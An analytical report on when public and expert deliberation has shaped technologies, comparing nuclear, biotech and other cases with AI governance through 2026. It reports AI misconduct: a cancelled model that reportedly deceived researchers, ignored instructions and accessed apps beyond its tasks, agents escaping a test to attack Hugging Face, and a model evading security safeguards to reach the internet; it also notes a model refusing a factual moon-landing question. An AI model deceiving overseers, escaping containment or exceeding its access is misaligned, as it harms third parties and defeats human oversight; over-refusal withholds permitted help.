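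The best counterexamples are countries that gave up plans for nuclear weapons. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that governments started or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. Sweden feared the Soviet Union, but abandoned its plans in the 1960s after a long public argument. Fear of a rival does not always override ethical objections, although cost also influenced Sweden's decision, as did the expectation that the United States would help in a war.

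### What carries over to AI

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear weapons, and American officials now ask much the same question about China that Truman asked about the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works describe large differences between the two technologies. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima.

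Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how rivals behave. It can also widen the range of policies people take seriously, since governments in the 1940s discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The comparison also offers warnings. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Rivals may similarly reject an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead. Soviet spies also infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which suggests that a company or country should not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end.

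These warnings depend on more similarity between nuclear weapons and AI than Hatz allows. A policy that failed for nuclear weapons may still work for AI if the reason it failed is absent. The point about spies probably carries over, because it depends more on people and information than on physics. The point about the 1946 plan depends on how far apart the rivals are and how much they distrust each other, which can change. The works in the review also mostly propose policies without testing them, so their number is weak evidence about which lessons are right.

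The Fermi–Rabi proposal shows why a particular policy can be hard to copy for AI. It relied on the fact that a country could not be confident in its hydrogen bomb without a test explosion that others could detect, whereas a developer can train and test an AI model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Several of the works that Hatz reviews therefore suggest monitoring advanced chips, which are physical objects made by a few suppliers, much as inspectors track nuclear material. But chips are harder to find because they are not radioactive, and someone who steals a finished model can copy it without the chips that trained it.

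## What deliberation has changed in AI so far

Deliberation about AI has mostly affected when companies release a model, how the model behaves and where they put the data centres that run it. It has had much less effect on capability research, the work of making models able to do more. The table shows where the main cases fall on the scale of effect.

| Case | Who deliberated | What was at stake | Effect |
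| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google employees | Military use | Google left; no detectable effect on the project |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI researchers | Release | Delayed by nearly nine months |
| Call for a six-month pause, 2023 | Researchers and campaigners | Capability research | No detectable effect |
| Anthropic's public principles, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Behaviour | Slightly redirected |
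| Data centres, 2024–2025 | Residents and local councils | Siting | Some projects stopped, others delayed or redesigned |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Experts and legislators | Developers' safety practices | Made subject to conditions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's management and safety staff | Release | One model stopped; its successor came out within weeks |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps, 2026 | Legislators | One harmful use | Banned after it had spread |

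### Researchers and staff

In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It published only a small version at first, because its researchers feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had built and published a copy of similar size, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

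The staged release did not slow the research. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. It offered GPT-3 only through an online service, so that it could cut off abusive users. The same arrangement let it charge for access, so caution explains only part of the choice.

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried to build ethical reflection into publishing by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions. Ethics reviewers examined 13 that had done well in technical review, and the organisers rejected four of these on ethical grounds. The conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues studied a sample of the 2020 statements in 2021, and Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues analysed the full set in 2022. The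 statements ranged from concrete accounts of possible harm to generalities, and researchers discussed benefits more readily than harms. Researchers wrote the statements after finishing the work, so the statements could have changed only later projects, and neither team set out to measure whether they did.

Google's employees had more immediate influence. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest hardly changed what the military could get, because the Pentagon turned to other contractors, including Palantir. By 2024 American forces were using Maven to help find targets for air strikes. The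 protest's effect on Google lasted nearly seven years, until the company dropped its pledge about weapons in February 2025. Two of its executives explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Staff have also used their power to stop a company from changing direction. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within five days.

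### A cancelled model and three dismissals

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

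This decision came before the public had used the model, and the people who made it had the power to enforce it. Ethics could explain the decision, but so could commercial interest, because a model that ignores instructions is a poor product. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

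OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited only two to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. Whether OpenAI used the delay to correct the faults matters more than how long it lasted. If it did, the cancellation also moved the technology slightly towards a better-behaved version. OpenAI wrote in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

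Less than two weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

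Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled. The cancellation suggests safety staff could still stop a release. But internal deliberation depends on people being willing to report bad results, and the three researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissal had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

Google had a similar dispute in 2020 over a paper on the harms of very large language models, including bias and energy use. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, co-wrote the paper. Leach (2026) writes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that Google ousted her instead of dealing with the harms. Google said it had accepted her resignation. The company went on to build much larger models.

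### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run the best-measured experiment in public input. The company trains its models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles for judging which of two answers is better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write an alternative. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

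Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the groups that agreed with it:

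score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed it.

A legal paper, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), praises the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly correct. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95% of A and half of B agree with a statement. Four-fifths of all participants support the statement, but it scores only 0.475 and fails. The objection is stronger for minorities that do not form a voting group of their own. If a religious minority made up 5% of each group and all its members rejected a statement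 that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.90.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and described what the AI should do more often than what it should avoid. Anthropic's text drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public's was mostly original.

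Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both scored about 72% on a test of general knowledge and 85% on school mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. People who tried both models found them about equally helpful but rated the company's slightly higher on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100.

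The public's model was also less likely to give the answers that Americans give in political surveys, whatever their politics. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to offer an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. It was more direct on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the company's model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so these differences are only indirect evidence that the public's principles caused the intended changes.

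Both were research models. Anthropic later took one principle from the exercise, respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in 2024. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it expects to keep revising, according to Fortune (2026). *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as an account of the company's own intentions and the final authority on its vision for the model. The public therefore had a small, traceable effect on a product but gained no continuing right to decide what the constitution says.

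### Other companies' exercises and citizens' panels

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. It then compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, the company's rulebook for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports about 80% agreement. That figure is hard to interpret because the model that applied the rules had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's.

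Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. The company did not accept proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences. It had reason to be cautious, because participants had judged single answers without considering what would happen if millions of people could request the same thing. But it did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so it could not check that it had understood them.

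Meta, the owner of Facebook, has held discussions with larger groups, including 1,545 people in four countries in 2023. Participants read briefing material, talk in groups of eight to ten, question experts and answer surveys before and after. Meta credits these forums with one specific product change, a tool for detecting speech in its virtual worlds, which came from a forum on bullying rather than AI. In November 2025 Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft, consulted 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were wary of using agents for high-risk medical and financial tasks but more open to it if users had to give final approval. It does not name any decision that changed as a result.

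Citizens' panels outside the companies have covered more topics but have had no power over developers. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes a jury of 24 people that made 25 recommendations on AI in Irish healthcare. In French-speaking Switzerland, an assembly of 40 citizens made 20 proposals on privacy, transparency and human control, which the university centre behind the assembly offers to policymakers as a "compass". EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* explains that the organisers chose the members from survey respondents who had expressed interest, so the panel may have left out people who care little about AI.

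In May 2026, California opened an online consultation on AI to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), from the governor's office, lists the most popular themes as holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. The results are advisory and reflect only the views of those who chose to take part.

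None of these exercises decided what a company would build. The companies mostly asked how a product should behave once they had decided to make it, and the public bodies asked what rules governments should adopt. Several people want to go further. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a global one to set the pace of frontier AI. Governments would still choose which advice to take from even a well-run assembly, as they usually do with mini-publics.

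### Calls to pause

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. None of the companies training the most capable models announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and OpenAI had normally left long gaps between generations anyway. Musk announced a new AI company that July.

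In October 2025 the institute went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, but frontier developers went on trying to build more capable systems. There is no agreed way to measure whether the statement's condition has been met, and the same is true of the societal consensus that the gene-editing summit set as a condition in 2015.

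Polls suggest that the signatories' unease is common. The polling centre AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% described themselves as worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% as optimistic or excited. But people who think AI is moving too fast may want stricter rules, a slower pace or a complete halt, and a politician who wants to act needs to know which of these they want.

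### Who spoke in the Senate

American senators had an early chance to consider a pause. Between 2023 and 2024, a Senate subcommittee held six hearings on overseeing AI and heard 15 hours of testimony. The table shows how many witnesses from each of Leach's categories appeared at the first five hearings.

| Affiliation | Witnesses |
| --- | --- |
| Technology companies | 8 |
| Universities, with ties to the technology industry | 2 |
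| Universities | 3 |
| News and broadcasting | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

None of the 17 represented a trade union or a consumer group. The sixth hearing was for people with inside knowledge of the industry.

Leach argues that industry witnesses persuaded senators that AI was inevitable, hugely beneficial and vital to American power. An executive from the chipmaker NVIDIA testified that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen".

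The hearings show how widely people shared this belief, but not where the senators got it. Leach looked for industry-friendly ideas and did not count how often senators rejected them. Booker and Blumenthal also made their remarks in the first two hearings, before the NVIDIA executive spoke in the third. The subcommittee also heard from Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, who had both signed the 2023 letter supporting a pause. Blumenthal heard the case for a pause from eminent scientists and still thought a pause was hopeless, partly because companies were already in what he called a gold rush.

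### Data centres

Residents have had more success opposing the data centers that AI depends on. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $18 billion in projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. The news site Heatmap found that at least 25 American projects were cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

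These figures probably overstate the effect on the industry. They include money that developers planned to spend over many years. Delayed projects may still go ahead, and some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway for lack of power or customers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, so they were clearly still finding sites.

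In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to the water it would use. The refusal led the developer to switch to a cooling system that needs far less water, but the developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and continued the project.

People who oppose data centres usually object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise or the loss of farmland. Like the residents near Fairchild's leaking chip plant, most of them are not trying to change the technology itself. They could still slow AI development without meaning to, because training the largest models takes enormous amounts of computing. But communities would have to refuse data centres faster than developers could find other sites, and so far that has not happened.

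### Laws

In California, expert advice led to a law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut a model down. That month he asked three academic and policy leaders for a report. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it, took no position on any particular bill but recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting serious incidents. They also warned, as Collingridge had, that early design choices can be hard to reverse.

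A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The law matches the report's advice closely enough to credit the report with some influence on its content. The narrower bill also met less resistance from companies, which may better explain why it became law. It sets conditions on frontier development, but a developer that discloses its risks can keep building more capable models. The state opened its public consultation on AI only after this law was in place.

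The European Union began earlier, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The obligations in the proposal depended mainly on how people used a system, for example to select job applicants. Legislators had not foreseen ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, and the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind it. They had to add such rules during the negotiations, but because the EU had started early, they could adapt an existing proposal. Since August 2025, the rules have required developers of the most capable models to test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

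In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed much of the original core of the Act. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. That delays the duties by 16 months for some systems and a year for others. Companies can keep selling the technology in the meantime.

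The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It came more than seven years after one such app, DeepNude, attracted wide attention in June 2019, and many similar tools had spread by then. The ban was still an ethical decision against a use that many people wanted, so cost and weak demand cannot explain it. It may not stop that use, because people can run similar software on their own computers.

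International agreements are weaker. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web (November 2026), they agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outsiders testing some of their models, so signing may have changed little.

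Britain still has no comparable general law on AI. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that existing law does not target the people who create AI systems, and that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

### Whether safety concerns have redirected research

Deliberation has altered AI's trajectory by changing how models behave. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, many of them worried about AI safety, developed an influential version in 2017 because they wanted systems to follow human wishes that are hard to write down as rules. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of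 a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

The method made models more helpful and less offensive, and it helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted to use. Concern about safety therefore changed how companies built AI and probably also sped up its spread. Using weakened bacteria similarly changed how scientists did recombinant DNA research and helped it spread.

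A more recent proposal could require developers to give up some capability. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of deception or dangerous plans. In July 2025 researchers from several companies and institutes, led by Korbak and Balesni, urged developers to consider how their training choices affect this ability, because some methods could make the reasoning unreadable. OpenAI made commitments to keep reasoning readable, and Balesni was working on such commitments with other companies before his dismissal. The commitments are easy to keep while readable reasoning works as well as the alternatives. If an unreadable method turns out to be much better, a developer will have to choose between a more capable model and one that people can monitor.

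## When deliberation worked, and whether AI meets those conditions

The table compares the main cases by when deliberation began, who could act on it and what changed. The last column gives the strongest explanation for the outcome other than deliberation. Where nothing changed, it gives a reason not to conclude too much from the failure.

| Case | When deliberation began | Who had power to act | Effect | How long it lasted | Strongest rival explanation |
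| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supersonic flight over American land | 1960s, before Concorde carried passengers | Aviation regulator | Stopped | Since 1973; repeal pending | High costs would have kept most airliners away |
| Shrinking of computer chips | Hardly at all | Chipmakers, and Congress as a funder | None detectable | – | Hardly anyone asked for slower progress |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971, before any practical use | Research funders | Delayed, then conditions | Pause of seven months to two years; rules for decades | Scientists feared stricter laws |
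| Gene laboratories in Cambridge, Massachusetts | 1976, before Harvard's laboratory was ready | City council | Delayed, then conditions | Seven-month pause; rules since 1977, with a gap | Harvard could not have started much sooner |
| Austrian nuclear power | 1976, during construction | Voters, then parliament | Stopped | Since 1978 | Some voters wanted the chancellor to resign |
| Outdoor tests of reflecting sunlight | Just before or after each test began | Funders, a university, a city council | Three projects stopped | Britain announced new tests in 2025 | A patent dispute, in one case |
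| American embryo research | 1970s, before the first IVF birth | Congress and presidents | Redirected to private and state money | Since 1975, with changes | Abortion politics outweighed ethical advice |
| British embryo research | 1982, four years after the first IVF birth | Parliament and a licensing body | Conditions | Since 1991 | The 14-day limit blocked no experiment until 2016 |
| Gene-edited babies | 1980s, before CRISPR | Legislators and drug regulators | Delayed, with one known breach | Still in force | Safety problems and low demand |
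| GM crops in the European Union | 1980s in Denmark; mostly after first sales elsewhere | Supermarkets and governments | Mostly stopped there | Since 1998 | Shoppers gained little from the crops |
| Sterile seeds | 1998, before any sale | The companies | Stopped | Since 1999 | Patents and contracts already protected sales |
| Human genome sequencing | 1988, before it began | The project's managers | None detectable | – | The main harms lay in later uses |
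| Hydrogen bomb | 1949, before a workable design | The president | None detectable | – | Secrecy kept the public out |
| American biological weapons | 1960s, after stockpiling | The president | Stopped | Since 1969 | Nuclear weapons made them redundant |

Fourteen cases cannot support firm rules, especially when historians and campaigners chose them for being interesting. The cases are also not independent. The Cambridge hearings followed from the argument that led to Asilomar, the scientists who met in Napa in 2015 modelled their meeting on Asilomar, and Matthew Meselson took part in two of the cases. Seven yes-or-no conditions seem to recur, but they can combine in 128 ways, so fourteen cases are too few to separate their effects.

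### Seven conditions and their exceptions

Deliberation has usually shaped a technology only when somebody had the power to refuse it. The aviation regulator, the Cambridge council and Britain's embryo authority all had that power. The scholars attached to the genome project did not, and nothing they wrote slowed the sequencing. The power to refuse does not guarantee restraint, since Truman had it and still approved work on the hydrogen bomb. Nor is it always necessary. In 1974 most American biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments without any legal order.

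A technology is easier to refuse where there is a chokepoint, such as a reactor site or a research grant. But chipmaking had a chokepoint by 2015, and nobody used it to slow miniaturisation. CRISPR has no comparable physical chokepoint, yet only three gene-edited children are known.

Several of the longest-lasting limits name a specific act that an inspector can check, such as exceeding Mach 1 or keeping an embryo beyond 14 days. Recombinant DNA was a general technique, but NIH governed it by sorting experiments according to risk. A thermonuclear test was a very specific act and only two countries were close to carrying one out, but both went ahead, so having a specific act and few actors is not enough. In Europe, GM crops disappeared from shops without an agreement among a few people, because each retailer feared losing customers to the others.

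Many of the successes, including sterile seeds, biological weapons and embryo editing, involved technologies that offered little profit or had a good substitute. This condition weakens the case for deliberation more than any other, because such technologies might have failed anyway. The best exception is Austria, where voters refused to open a reactor that was already finished.

The United States feared the Soviet Union and so rejected the advice against developing the hydrogen bomb. Sweden also feared the Soviet Union but gave up its plans for nuclear weapons, partly because it expected American help in a war. The United States gave up biological weapons even though it distrusted the Soviet Union, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that fears a rival can apparently still give up a weapon, provided it has another means of defence.

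Visible harm also helps, as the sonic booms over Oklahoma City did, but it is not always needed. The scientists at Asilomar had no accident to point to, and Austrians voted against their reactor more than seven years before Chernobyl. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima and opponents of vaccine challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, but it is unsure whether such events caused the opposition or just gave opponents memorable examples.

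The power to refuse and a specific act to prohibit are probably the most useful of these conditions, because a legislature can create both, whereas it cannot stop a technology from being profitable or a rival from being a threat.

### Two surveys of restraint

Matthijs Maas has collected the widest set of cases, with about 160 candidates by his count, though he said many need much more investigation. Besides abandoned weapons, his Verfassungsblog essay lists mechanised sawmills, which went unused in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. It also lists a Soviet forerunner of the internet, which a committee cancelled, and a ten-year American military programme to build "machines that think", which lost its funding in the early 1990s.

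Maas concludes that the record of restraint is better than would be expected from rational self-interest. His list shows that people leave many technologies unbuilt, but few of his examples have much to do with ethics. A legal misunderstanding held back the sawmills, and the American programme lost its funding to more practical uses of computing. The survey also has no matching list of technologies that people considered and then built, so we cannot tell from it how common restraint is.

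Maas himself is cautious about applying it to AI. He thinks countries found it easier to hold back from a technology on their own when it took a long time to develop, had uncertain benefits and had no profitable uses during development. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. He finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI.

AI Impacts examined fewer cases in more depth. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. In its summary, the group concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. In a small field, such norms can depend on a few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. The group's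 *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists over ten other possible cases, including airships and fracking, that it has not investigated.

The main doubt about these three cases is whether anyone could have captured the value that society gave up. This doubt applies to reactors as well as vaccines, because a utility earns nothing from cleaner air. If companies could not have captured the value, they never had a trillion-dollar incentive to resist. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own conclusion.

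The doubt is weaker for geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* estimates that reflecting sunlight would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring a large country at least tens of billions. A large country could therefore gain even if it paid the full cost itself. But much of the benefit would come later in the century, so governments have lost less by waiting than these figures imply.

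Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protests raised the probability of Harvard ending its SCoPEx experiment by 30 to 60 percentage points, of Europe halting GM crops by 30 to 50, and of Sweden deciding against nuclear weapons by 1 to 15. Harrison spent only two to four hours researching each case and has taken part in AI protests, so the numbers are rough personal judgements. The order of the estimates is more believable than their sizes. Protest seems to have had more effect on a university experiment than on a decision about national defence.

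### Where AI meets the conditions

Only a few companies train the most capable models. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Two have since delayed training, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI put off training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model, the first stage of building it, until at least January. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones.

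These are the clearest examples so far of developers holding back capability research. But the delays are short, and the companies can end them whenever they like.

The supply of chips is a chokepoint. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the specialised memory and lithography machines (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking, counting chips of all kinds, in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

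Governments already use this chokepoint, but to stay ahead in the race rather than slow it. Chhabra (2025), representing Anthropic, testified to the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. But export controls also give China a reason to build a supply chain that nobody else can block.

Training takes place at large sites that are hard to hide. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors could therefore find training much more easily than use. They would still have to work out what the chips were doing, because AI Impacts warns that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

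AI has also had a visible accident, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down, the other being that AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026). He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The attack clearly influenced some executives, but it injured nobody and did little economic damage, and the public is less likely to notice it than eight sonic booms a day.

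### Where AI falls short

AI most clearly fails the condition of low profit. In 2023 AI Impacts put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. Two years later, four companies alone invested roughly $400 billion. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a $30 trillion market, when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Much of the money from that market would go to the AI companies themselves, so the doubt about who could capture the value hardly applies to AI. Harrison suggests that the best time for AI protests may have been the 2010s, when universities dominated the research.

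AI also has too many uses for a ban as simple as a speed limit. More than a billion people use it, and few of them would accept losing it. The closest equivalent to Mach 1 is a limit on the amount of computing that developers may use to train a model. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years, if training lasted as long. At the higher rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would have to cover clusters small enough to hide.

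Finished models are even harder to control. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that anyone can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The best open-weight models are only months behind the strongest public ones.

The remaining obstacle is rivalry between the United States and China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreed by two leading powers. In the model, a country that slows down alone is left vulnerable to the other's progress. Both can gain by slowing down together, but only while each would still have time to respond if the other secretly went ahead. Herbert York thought the United States had enough time to respond on the hydrogen bomb, because a Soviet test would have given it warning. A secret AI training run might give no warning.

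Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. It said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

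Diplomats have made some progress, including a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Hatz finds that researchers conclude from nuclear history that a powerful new technology can briefly make ambitious international plans politically possible, but that most of those plans fail.

### Whether to preserve the option of stopping

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. Under the system he has in mind, countries would ban training that uses more than a set amount of computing, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the limit, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

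He identifies 15 ways to lose this option, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. For example, a government that refuses inspections can later allow them. But researchers cannot forget a more efficient training method, and a developer cannot prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

Since nobody knows where the points of no return are, Barnett wants governments to prepare early. He recommends tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, making developers report what their models can do, and sharing information with China. None of these steps would halt AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does propose a halt, but concedes that the American and Chinese governments are not yet worried enough to agree to one.

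There is some historical support for Barnett's argument about timing. Biologists paused recombinant DNA research before an industry depended on it, whereas the later pause on dangerous flu experiments affected laboratories and careers that already depended on the work. The START treaties are also a precedent for inspections between rivals, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

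The argument is weaker on cost. Barnett calls the cost relatively small, but Croy's objection to Collingridge also applies here, because nobody can decide how much an option is worth without some forecast of the danger. Tracking chips costs little compared with a halt, so even a modest risk could justify it, but restricting research would require a much stronger forecast.

### The risk of acting too early

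Early limits can forfeit benefits and lock in mistakes. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the trade-off between developing a technology and waiting. People learn about the technology either way, but developing it is risky because they cannot undo it, and waiting means going without its benefits. Restraint now preserves the option to stop later. Even so, the paper judges the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them.

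Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He compares alignment research on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two would now be valuable.

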